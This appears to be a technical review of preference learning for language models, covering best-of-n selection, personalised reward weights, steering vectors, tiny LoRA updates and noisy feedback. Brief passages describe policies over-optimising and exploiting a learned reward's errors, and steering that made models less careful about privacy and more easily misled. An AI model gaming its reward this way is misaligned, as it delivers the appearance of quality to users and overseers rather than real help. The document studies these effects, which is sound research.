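These figures are gains in the learned reward, and the user gets only part of them if that reward is imperfect. Suppose the reward orders two-thirds of the pairs of drafts correctly. If the reward and the user's true preference are both normally distributed, their correlation is 0.5, and the user gets half of the gain. The best of 16 drafts would then be about 0.9 standard deviations better for the user, rather than 1.8.

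Best-of-n can also move the policy only a limited distance. Its KL divergence from the original policy is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.8 nats for 16 drafts and 4.5 nats for 256. Every reply the user sees is one that the original policy wrote, so a style that is very rare in its drafts stays out of reach whatever the weights are. A developer can widen the choice by requesting drafts in different styles, but the model must still be able to write in the style the user wants.

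### Over-optimisation with 14 weights

Best-of-n can lead to over-optimisation. Go and colleagues tested for this using Gao and colleagues' design, in which a "gold" reward model replaces human judges.

They then calculated the rank correlation between the fitted reward's average score and the gold score as n increased. A value of 1 means the gold score rose every time the fitted reward did, and a value near 0 means a higher fitted reward no longer indicated better replies.

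| Reward | Largest n | Assistant conversations | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weights, ratings from GPT-3.5 | 16 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| 14 weights, ratings from Flan-T5-XL | 256 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 256 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The fair comparison is between the two Flan-T5-XL rows, where the 14 weights did far better. The GPT-3.5 version has the highest correlations, but it was put under much less optimisation because its ratings were too expensive to collect for more than 16 drafts per prompt.

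The advantage probably arises because 14 weights can't easily fit chance patterns in the training data. In a separate test, Go and colleagues trained two reward models of each type on different halves of the data, used one to pick drafts and checked whether the other agreed. The two fine-tuned models disagreed more as n grew, while the pairs of compositional models remained in close agreement.

Such agreement does not protect against errors in the features. If the language model gives high factuality ratings to confident false answers, every fit to those ratings will have the same error, and selecting from more drafts will find more of these answers.

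### Personal weights in LoRe

One set of weights can't suit people who disagree. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that if 51% of users prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other, always giving the first leaves 49% dissatisfied. But fitting a separate set of 4,096 weights for each person would take far more comparisons than anyone will make.

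Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reduce the number of personal weights by assuming that everyone's reward is a blend of the same few rewards. Let e(x, y) be a frozen embedding of 4,096 numbers and A a table of B rows with 4,096 numbers each. The shared part of the model is

R(x, y) = A e(x, y)

which gives B scores for each reply, and the reward for user i is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · R(x, y)

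The personal vector wᵢ has B weights, none of them negative, which add up to one. If one of the shared scores happened to measure brevity and another measured detail, a user might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Nobody decides in advance what the shared scores measure, because the fit finds A and all the personal weights together. With y⁺ for the preferred reply and y⁻ for the rejected one, it minimises the sum over users of each user's average loss

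−log σ( wᵢ · ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ) )

For a new user, the system keeps A fixed and minimises the same loss over only that user's weights. With B = 8, A contains 32,768 parameters learned from many users' data, and each new user adds only seven free parameters.

Bose and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The PRISM dataset, the largest of the three with real people, contains the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, collected in live conversations with 21 language models. The table shows accuracy on new users' comparisons.

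| Dataset | Comparisons from each new user | One shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 new users | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM dataset, 643 new users | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users are blends of ten existing reward models, so they satisfy the method's main assumption by construction. The ten-point gain on the PRISM dataset is the most impressive result because those users are real. It is also surprisingly large, given that four comparisons are hardly enough to estimate a single number. LoRe was 71.0% accurate both for these new users and for the people whose comparisons had trained the shared scores.

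### A preprocessing bug and a null result

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reported a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each preferred reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, so the rejected text reached the embedding model surrounded by brackets and quotation marks. A reward function could identify the rejected reply from the punctuation alone. With the formatting fixed, LoRe's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings.

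Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates the bug affected the published figures. It is still unclear how the bug produced 71%, because a shared reward could have learned to spot the brackets just as easily, yet its published accuracy was only 61%. The ten-point gain should therefore not count as evidence for personal weights unless someone reproduces it with corrected data. Nobody has reported a corrected run for the other two datasets, so those gains also remain uncertain.

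Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation:

wᵢ = w̄ + δᵢ

Setting every δᵢ to zero leaves a single reward for everyone, so comparing the two versions measures how much the personal part contributes. Unlike in LoRe, weights can be negative, so one user can like exactly what another dislikes. The fit also penalises large values in both the shared and personal parts.

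They tested the method on the PRISM dataset, with 1,029 users, and on a sample of 200 users from Community Alignment, a five-country dataset. The Community Alignment users had a median of 225 comparisons each. On that sample, the method was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the existing reward model, while corrected LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate. LoRe overfitted badly, with 99.5% accuracy on its training comparisons and 61% on new ones.

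All of the three-point gain came from the shared weights. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Personal weights did not help even people with at least 250 comparisons, and removing the penalty on those weights made no difference. For 60 new users, the shared weights were right 66.6% of the time. Personal weights fitted to five comparisons lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and those fitted to 50 lowered it to 66.1%.

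Once the embeddings were ready, each fit for the 200 users took about three minutes on an ordinary processor, and the GPU bill for the whole project was under $15. A developer could easily run the same check before promising users a personalised model.

### What the null result can show

A method may find no personal preferences because it can't detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues ran two controls with preferences they had planted. In the first, 60 artificial users had different likes and dislikes among ten qualities. In one test, a user's own weights predicted their choices 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single set shared by all users.

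The second control used the real replies in the PRISM dataset. The researchers removed any existing preference along one direction in the embeddings, then made one group of users favour that direction and another oppose it. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method can therefore recover strong personal preferences from as little data per person as PRISM provides.

Together, these results are good evidence against large personal differences of the kind LoRe assumes, at least in these two datasets with these embeddings. The Community Alignment test had about 9,000 held-out comparisons, so an average gain of much more than one percentage point would probably have been visible.

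The null result does not show that people want the same things. The weakest planted preference was half as large as the typical difference between two replies' embeddings, which is a strong signal, so the controls don't show whether the method can detect a much weaker one. Fixed weights could also miss a preference that depends on the question, such as the earlier example of preferring short replies to simple questions and long replies to hard ones.

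The embeddings may also be part of the problem. They came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and nothing in that training favoured keeping information about qualities on which people disagree. The controls can't rule this out, because the researchers defined both sets of planted preferences as directions in those same embeddings, so the needed information was certain to be there.

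### Evidence from simulated raters and real people

Barreto and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. Their reward-feature model also uses a weighted sum with personal weights, but it learns the features by training a 2-billion-parameter language model on data that records who made each comparison. They also trained an ordinary reward model without that information and refitted only its last layer for each new user, which gave no benefit over the shared reward. With the reward-feature model, ten comparisons from a new user were enough to predict about 70% of that person's other choices.

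The raters in that experiment were simulated. Each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, so they disagreed far more systematically than real people probably do. In another test, existing reward models served as the raters, and the researchers kept only examples on which at least three disagreed with the majority. The new features matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The experiments therefore show how to learn personal weights when people differ strongly, but they don't measure how much real people differ.

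Barreto and colleagues also work out what kind of data such a model needs. If m raters each judge n pairs, the gap between a fixed model's loss on the training data and its loss on new people is, with high probability, at most about

√( (2g/m) × (W/n + D) )

plus a smaller term. W is how much the loss varies within one person's comparisons, D is how much the average loss varies between people, and g depends on the required confidence. More comparisons per rater reduce only the W term. With a budget of 3,000 comparisons, the bound is tightest if 3,000 people judge one pair each. The shared features thus benefit from many different people, even though each new user must later supply several comparisons of their own.

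Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) ran the main test with real people in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They use the same weighted sum as the reward-feature model and choose each question to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights as much as possible. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

The researchers recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons determined each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's ordinary reply and the other was a personalised revision. To produce the revision, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite its reply in many styles, such as formal and confident, and picked the version that best fitted the volunteer's weights. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

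This result shows that people received better answers, which predictive accuracy on old comparisons can't establish, but it doesn't show that the personal weights caused the improvement. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, and may well have shared a taste for certain styles. Revisions chosen with the group's average weights might have won just as often. The study didn't test those, or revisions chosen with another volunteer's weights. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time while others were nearly indifferent, as one would expect if everyone received the same change of style and only some of them liked it.

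Shenfeld and colleagues also report win rates of 77% after five comparisons and 80% after ten on the PRISM dataset. GPT-4o supplied these preferences by playing the participants, because the method needs several people to judge the same pair of replies and the original data doesn't provide that. A language model playing a person from a written profile probably follows the profile much more consistently than the person would, so these figures don't offset the null result.

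Two benchmarks suggest that personal preferences exist but that comparisons may be a poor way to learn them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that current reward models fall far short of the near-perfect accuracy possible on its tests of individual preference, and that larger models are not reliably better. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests a ranker that uses a profile of each user's content but none of their comparisons. It chose among 64 drafts as well as the best of six methods that learn from a user's labelled data. The six included LoRe and the method of Shenfeld and colleagues. The test measured word overlap with a reference text, which is only a rough guide to what a user would like.

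Personal weights worked better in the shopping study described earlier, but whether someone allows an automatic purchase is a much narrower question than which of two essays they prefer.

For written replies, the most useful test compares a person's own weights with the shared weights and with another person's weights on new comparisons. This test needs a lot of data. Suppose personal and shared weights disagree on 15% of pairs, and the personal ones are right 3 percentage points more often overall. That gain reaches twice its standard error only after about 660 new comparisons, so a developer would have to pool comparisons from many users.

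## Changing a model's outputs with few trained parameters

To change what a model writes, rather than choose among its drafts, a developer can keep the original weights fixed and add a small correction to the final token scores, a vector inside the network, or a compact update to the weights.

### Correcting the token scores

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to the score of a token with a 10% chance raises its chance to 23% and lowers every other token's chance by about 15% of its previous value. Editing the scores therefore has a predictable effect on the next token.

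*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose such edits without training. The method uses a collection of texts to measure how strongly each token is associated with a quality such as politeness or a certain reading level.

Lee and In (2026), in *PALC*, learn the edits from comparisons instead. Their small network reads h, the 4,096 numbers with which a 7-billion-parameter model represents the text so far, and produces a correction for each of 32,000 tokens:

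z = max(0, D h)

m = U z

new scores = old scores + γ m

The table D reduces the 4,096 numbers to 256, and the table U expands those into 32,000 corrections. Together they contain 256 × (4,096 + 32,000) = 9,240,576 parameters, or 0.13% of the model. A single table that turned the 4,096 numbers directly into 32,000 corrections would need 131 million parameters. The corrections change with every token because h does. γ sets their strength, and a developer can change it without retraining.

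*PALC* trains with a loss like DPO's, but without the frozen starting policy. It used GPT-5 to compare PALC's replies with those of other methods, including GenARM, which uses another 7-billion-parameter model to guide the choice of each token.

| Compared with | PALC's win rate, counting ties as half |
|---|---|
| Averaged steering vector | 77% |
| Starting model | 58% |
| Trained steering vector (BiPO) | 49% |
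| GenARM | 44% |
| Full DPO training | 41% |

The percentages for wins, ties and losses are all multiples of one-third, which suggests 300 test prompts and a standard error of about 3 points. PALC therefore improves on the starting model but loses to full preference training by a similar margin. It only ties with BiPO, which trains a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

PALC adds 8% to response time, while GenARM roughly triples it. A model trained with DPO runs at its original speed, so compared with DPO, PALC saves work only during training.

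Lee and In conclude that human preferences lie in surprisingly few dimensions, because PALC still works with a very narrow middle layer. The evidence for this is weak, since with a layer of 16 numbers instead of 256, the win rate against the starting model was 53.7%, little more than one standard error above 50%. With 4,096 numbers, the win rate fell to 18%. *PALC* attributes this fall to overfitting, but DPO trains many more parameters without a similar fall, so the lack of a penalty for drifting from the starting policy is probably part of the cause. All these results come from one starting model, one dataset and one judge.

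### Steering vectors from averages and from training

Between the input and the final scores, each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. A *steering vector* v is a fixed list of the same length, which the software adds at one or more layers:

new activations = activations + λv

Here λ sets the strength. The simplest way to find v, contrastive activation addition (CAA), is to run the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies and average the differences:

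v = average of (activations for the preferred reply − activations for the rejected reply)

Averaging across pairs mostly cancels out differences in topic, which vary from pair to pair, and keeps what the preferred replies have in common. This requires no training. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) reports that vectors computed from about a hundred pairs never did worse than DPO and often did much better.

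BiPO, short for bi-directional preference optimisation, trains the vector to fit the comparisons. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, give its objective, which amounts to minimising

loss = −log σ( dβ [ log( π(w | dv) / π(w) ) − log( π(l | dv) / π(l) ) ] )

where π(w) is the unsteered model's probability of writing the preferred reply, π(w | dv) is the probability after adding dv to the activations, and l is the rejected reply. The sign d is +1 or −1 at random. When it is +1, this is the DPO loss with the steered model as the policy and the unsteered model as the starting policy. When it is −1, subtracting the vector has to make the rejected reply more likely. The result is a single vector that works in both directions.

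YaPO uses the same loss but trains a vector in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder. It converts the activations into features, adds the vector, sets negative features to zero and converts the result back into activations. It then adds back the part of the original activations that the autoencoder failed to capture.

YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 within 150 training steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. Bounhar and colleagues tested the vectors on Gemma 2 2B with questions about everyday customs in countries that share a language. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions that name the country or region.

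| Places | Unsteered | Averages (CAA) | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Portuguese-speaking countries | 26.2% | 42.8% | 31.2% | 44.0% |
| Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the Levant and Morocco | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.9% | 24.7% |

YaPO came first in both groups, but on the Portuguese questions it was only 1.2 points ahead of a simple average. That average beat BiPO by almost 12 points, whereas BiPO did far better than averaging in the PALC tests. A trained vector is evidently not always better than an average, and it makes sense to try the average first because it takes little work.

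### Preferences that depend on the context

A fixed vector contains no information about the prompt. If the later layers respond to it the same way on every prompt, it works like the single weight on length in the earlier example, where a user prefers short replies to simple questions and long replies to hard ones. It can only make short replies more likely for both kinds of question or less likely for both, so the best compromise is to leave reply length unchanged.

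A network that takes the activations as input can push in opposite directions for the two kinds of question. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) built one that works on sparse autoencoder features. For each token, their adapter uses the activations at one layer to select which of about 65,000 features to strengthen or weaken, and it changes only 95 on average. They trained it on UltraFeedback with the SimPO loss and compared it with averaged vectors computed from 1,000 pairs.

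| Version of Gemma 2 2B | Preference loss |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.99 |
| Best averaged vector, ordinary activations | 5.64 |
| Best averaged vector, sparse features | 5.39 |
| Input-dependent adapter | 2.58 |
| Full SimPO training | 2.19 |

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that one universal vector doesn't have enough capacity for such varied preferences. The gap is large, but the experiment doesn't isolate its cause, because the averaged vectors weren't trained to reduce the loss. The researchers extend their conclusion to trained vectors such as BiPO's without testing one. The adapter changes few features but trains about 150 million parameters, compared with 2,304 numbers in an ordinary steering vector for this model.

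The averaged vectors' results are also odd. At a strength of 0.1, the vector for ordinary activations already lowered the loss to 5.69, and making it twenty times as strong lowered the loss by only another 0.05. A real steering effect would probably grow more steadily. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a difference in how the researchers measured the unsteered model.

As further evidence for the adapter, Ferrao and colleagues report that a linear classifier on the model's activations distinguished preferred from rejected replies with only 55% accuracy. But they trained it on just 800 examples. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear head on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using a larger model, and it reached 82%.

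The sparse features also show what the adapter learned. A language model grouped them by their descriptions, and the researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time. The loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the changes to features for style and layout, such as dashes and paragraph openings, but only to 2.63 without the changes to features for honesty, ethics and safety. The adapter had therefore reduced the loss mostly by changing presentation. The grouping was imperfect, but plausible sorting errors could not explain a difference this large.

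Training the adapter took 52 GB of memory and 50 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 93 GB and 105 minutes for full training. The adapter still needs about half the memory and time because every training step runs the whole model and sends gradients back through its later layers.

### Damage to fluency and ability

The adapter reached a low preference loss but did not produce good replies. The table shows each model's performance before and after steering. AlpacaEval tests open-ended replies.

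| Model | School maths | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% → 7% | 8.5% → 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76% → 0% | 34.7% → 0.2% |

In one example, the steered model ran its words together without spaces. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extreme values because the SimPO loss has no KL penalty. Full SimPO training of the smaller model damaged its maths just as badly, so steering isn't the only possible cause. But a publicly available 9-billion-parameter model with full SimPO training scored 78% in maths. When the researchers trained a new adapter that couldn't change style features, the larger model recovered to 19% in maths and 5.6% on AlpacaEval.

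Freezing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its abilities, because the later layers now receive activations unlike any they received in training.

Stronger steering generally causes a larger drop in output quality. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions such as joy and anger. They used GPT-4o to check whether the writing expressed the intended emotion and to rate its quality from 1 to 5.

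| Method | Intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Instruction with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vectors at two middle layers, strength 3 | 50.3% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vectors at two middle layers, strength 5 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vectors at every layer, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
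| Vectors at every layer, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

With a plain instruction, outputs expressed the emotion as often as they did with the stronger vectors at the middle layers, and lost less quality. If a user can put a preference into words, prompting is the first method to try. Vectors still offer finer control over intensity, because their strength can take any value.

Steering can also have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering towards joy made models more easily misled by false statements, less careful about privacy and more biased in their preferences. Steering towards anger made them more toxic but less likely to leak private information.

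Bounhar and colleagues report that YaPO caused no measurable loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This is only partly reassuring, because such tests can miss damage to free writing. The smaller model that Ferrao and colleagues steered gained 12 points on MMLU while its open-ended replies deteriorated badly.

### Thirteen numbers in the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which has nothing to do with the LoRe method for personal rewards, is a common way to fine-tune a model with fewer parameters. It freezes a table of weights W and adds the product of two thin tables:

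W′ = W + AB

For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the thinnest version trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Across a whole 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that still adds up to about 3 million, according to Morris and colleagues. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses far fewer:

W′ = W + UΣ( v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + ... )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in the original weights, and the P tables contain fixed random numbers. Training changes only the v's. Many weight tables can share the same v's, so the whole network can have just 13 trained parameters, or even one.

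The rise described earlier, from 76% to 91% on the school maths problems of GSM8K, came from training 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning. Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

Morris and colleagues explain the difference by what the parameters have to store under each method. A written solution contains hundreds of tokens, and nothing in it shows which ones matter, so the model is trained to reproduce them all. A right-or-wrong mark provides at most one bit of information, but all of that information is about whether the attempt succeeded. This is a hypothesis, and the two methods also used different data. Reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts, while supervised training used solutions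 from elsewhere. They note that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much the model learned. In another set-up in the same paper, the same model scored 88.2% before training, and training 13 parameters raised its score to 91.8%. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from factors such as answer format, which also explained much of the variation in Li's experiments.

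Results on six harder maths tests provide better evidence. Training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full training, which reached 55.2%. Training 196 parameters achieved 87% of that gain.

Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen had already seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making solutions longer. In their tests, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to nearly match the results of full training.

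The reward came from an answer key, not from human preferences. A reward model could replace the key, but someone would have to collect comparisons to train it, and the policy could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Training so few parameters would cut the memory needed for the policy in the earlier example from 112 GB to little more than 14 GB, plus activations. Generating the roughly 90,000 sampled solutions would still take as long as before.

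Steering vectors can produce similar gains. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only steering vectors with reinforcement learning and matched fully trained models on standard maths tests. According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), many researchers think these vectors strengthen computations the model already performs rather than add new ones.

### Constant vectors in image and video models

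The most thorough test of this idea so far is *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, November 2026), which studied image and video generators. The team started from eight public models that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning. They froze each original model, added constant vectors throughout it, and adjusted those vectors to match the improved model's predictions as closely as possible, without using a reward.

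One method for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses 188 vectors of 1,536 numbers each, or 288,768 parameters, to imitate a reinforcement-learning update that had 18.8 million. The vectors differ by layer and between early and late stages of image generation, but they are the same for every prompt.

The vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the reward gain in six image models, and 90% and 112% in two video models. The table gives the percentages for three versions of Stable Diffusion. PickScore is a reward model trained on people's choices between images.

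| Reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors | Vectors trained directly by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 61% | 91% | 104% |
| Rendering the requested text | 22% | 94% | 105% |
| Drawing the requested objects | 12% | 96% | not tested |

The first two columns of results cast further doubt on the conclusion that Ferrao and colleagues drew from averaged vectors. An average can miss most of what a constant vector can do, at least in image models. In the last column, reinforcement learning trained only the vectors, starting from zero, yet the gains were slightly larger than those from full updates. In a study, 25 raters preferred the steered images to the original model's 60% to 65% of the time and liked them about as much as those from the fully trained models.

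#### How a constant vector can have varying effects

Rendering requested text seems to need a different change for every prompt. The frozen model supplies that variation. In Stable Diffusion, each part of the image divides its attention between the text and the rest of the image. If a part gives a share m of its attention to the text, then a constant shift k in how the text presents itself changes that share to m′, where, in a simplified case,

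m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × e^(q·k/√d)

The query q, a vector with d entries, represents what information is relevant to this part of the image, and it depends on the prompt. If the exponent is +1 for one prompt and −1 for another, the same vector raises attention from 50% to 73% for the first and lowers it from 50% to 27% for the second.

The user who wanted short replies to some prompts and long replies to others needs this pattern. The earlier argument ruled it out only by assuming that later layers respond to a fixed vector in the same way on every prompt. A fixed vector can serve a preference that depends on context, but only if the frozen model already computes the relevant distinction and the vector happens to act on it.

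Meral and colleagues tested this route by giving the image parts the original, unsteered text activations while leaving everything else steered. Only 21% of the gain in text rendering and 11% of the gain in PickScore remained.

The same mechanism may be weaker in language models. If every token receives the same shift, the shared factor cancels out, so any variation has to come from other parts of the network. The maths results suggest that this can happen, but they don't show that a constant vector can represent one person's varied tastes.

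Constant vectors did less well when the original model lacked the required knowledge. Meral and colleagues used them to imitate updates that had taught image models to draw six fictional people. The vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. When the updates came from reinforcement learning, a LoRA of that size had no detectable advantage.

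The vectors also reproduced unwanted effects of reinforcement learning. The PickScore-trained model's images had 55% of the original colour variation, and the steered model's had 54%. Variety among images for the same prompt fell to 52% of the original in both. If a reward favours dull colours or repetitive pictures, training only a few parameters does not prevent those effects.

### Small to store, expensive to find

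A method's parameter count says little about the work needed to find good values.

| Method | Fitted numbers | Work needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector in Ferrao and colleagues | 2,304 | one reading of 1,000 pairs, no training |
| PALC | 9.2 million | one pass through a dataset of comparisons |
| Sparse-feature adapter in Ferrao and colleagues | about 150 million | about 8 hours on one GPU |
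| TinyLoRA | 13 | about 90,000 sampled solutions |
| Image vectors trained on PickScore | 288,768 | about 750,000 generated images, 123 GPU-hours |

TinyLoRA trains the fewest parameters, but an averaged vector takes far less work to produce. Copying an existing improvement is much easier than discovering one. Meral and colleagues needed at most 17 GPU-hours, including the time to generate examples, to fit vectors to an image model that someone else had already trained with reinforcement learning.

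Small updates are most useful to a company that wants many versions of one model. Storing 13 numbers for each of a million users would take 26 MB, while a vector of 4,096 numbers per user would take about 8 GB and a PALC correction per user about 18 TB. As with personal reward weights, the problem is getting enough comparisons from each person to fit that person's update.

A practical compromise would be to train a vector or a PALC correction on many users' comparisons and let each person choose only its strength, through a few comparisons like those for reply length. Only one number would then be personal. These experiments did not test whether people benefit from choosing their own strength. In PALC's tests, values of γ from 0.5 to 3 gave win rates of 55% to 58% against the starting model, so on average the exact setting mattered little within that range. A value of 10 made the replies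 worse than the starting model's.

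## Errors and bias in the feedback

Fitting a single parameter takes little feedback, but errors and bias in that feedback can still skew the result. People press the wrong button, reward flattery, change their minds, and can't give feedback on help they were never offered. Collecting more of the same feedback fixes only some of these problems.

### Random and systematic label flips

Suppose a person reports the opposite of their preference in a share f of comparisons. If they truly prefer reply A with probability P, they choose it in the data with probability

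f + (1 − 2f)P

*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) applies the same formula to the successes and failures that a working system records. With a true score gap of 1.0, P is 73%. If one label in five is flipped, A wins only 20% + 0.6 × 73% = 64% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit estimates the gap at about 0.57. A true gap of 3.0 shrinks to about 1.2. However large the true gap is, the estimate can't exceed log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

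Random flips don't change which reply scores higher on average, so software that picks the best draft can still pick the right one. But flips shrink the measured difference between replies, which makes a fixed threshold more vulnerable. The earlier rule, which uses a slower model only if its answers are at least 0.8 better, would reject a model that is really 1.0 better, and more data would make that wrong decision more certain.

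A developer who knows the fraction of flipped labels, f, can correct the observed preference rate by subtracting f and dividing by 1 − 2f. The correction also magnifies sampling error, so with 20% of labels flipped, estimating the gap as precisely as with clean labels takes about 3.3 times as many comparisons. At 50%, the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar correction for DPO and puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%. Developers can estimate f by mixing in a few pairs with an obvious answer, although people probably make fewer mistakes on those than on real pairs.

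Label flips that depend on the replies' content do more damage than random ones. If a tired owner picks the shorter of two long replies without reading either, the fit gives too much weight to brevity, and more labels from the same tired owner won't correct this. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the chance of a flip vary from one comparison to the next.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated both kinds of flip at rates from 10% to 40% when fitting a weighted sum of features. With clean labels, the fitted weights pointed about 9 degrees away from the true ones. The angle rose to 22 degrees with random flips and 34 degrees with flips tied to an irrelevant feature. Correcting for a single overall flip rate reduced the total error in the weights by about a third for random flips and a sixth for feature-linked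 flips, but left both angles unchanged because it mostly fixes the size of the weights.

Luo and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. When 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels were randomly flipped, DPO won 46%, 42% and 35% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels. Their method gives less weight to labels that the partly trained model strongly contradicts, and it won 53% to 55% at all three flip rates. But it also won 53% with no added flips, so much of its advantage must come from something else, perhaps from handling mistakes already in the data.

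At most half of the labels that this method marked as suspect had been flipped. When the choice is close, nobody can reliably tell from one label whether it was flipped. With a score gap of 1.0, and flipped and correct labels equally common, even someone who knew the true scores would misclassify 27% of the labels. The owner of a small calibration can more simply answer the doubtful question again.

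### Feedback in real conversations

Most users never compare two replies for a developer, but they complain in the chat. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations and found that more than half contained feedback, such as a request to label the axis of a plot. Praise was rare, and some of it was for replies that broke the model's safety rules. A system that treats all praise as approval would reinforce those replies.

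Finding the feedback automatically is also error-prone. When GPT-4o-mini searched the same conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it marked contained feedback.

Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite replies that users had complained about, and trained two smaller models on the rewrites. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint improved the trained models' scores in three of four tests on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but lowered them in all four tests on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions. In one WildBench test, the score dropped from 52 to 32.

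Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to use. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the errors with feedback explaining how to fix them, and 86% without feedback. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 78% and 43%. In the cases where Gemini had fixed the error only with feedback, a stronger model asked to compare the two versions preferred the correct one just 55% of the time.

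That figure fell to 34% on real complaints. However, the automatic check of whether a reply had dealt with the complaint agreed only weakly with a human annotator, so the planted errors are better evidence. WildBench also uses a language model as the judge, so some of the losses Liu and colleagues measured may be judging errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded about half of the real feedback because it wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The excluded half is probably more useful for an assistant that serves one person.

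### Outcomes the assistant never sees

A bank must make a loan to learn whether the borrower will repay it. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, calls this the selective labels problem. An assistant has the same problem, because it must offer help to learn whether the help is welcome.

Suppose an assistant scores each opportunity to help from 0 to 1 and offers help when the score reaches a threshold. The threshold can be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and it starts at 0.6. After each reaction, the assistant switches to the threshold that would have made the fewest mistakes on the cases recorded so far, or to the lowest of those tied.

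| Case | Score | Would the user welcome help? | Action | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | no | offers | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.91 | yes | offers | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.73 | no | offers | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.66 | yes | silent | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.77 | yes | silent | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.62 | yes | silent | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.95 | yes | offers | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.72 | yes | silent | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.55 | no | silent | 0.8 |
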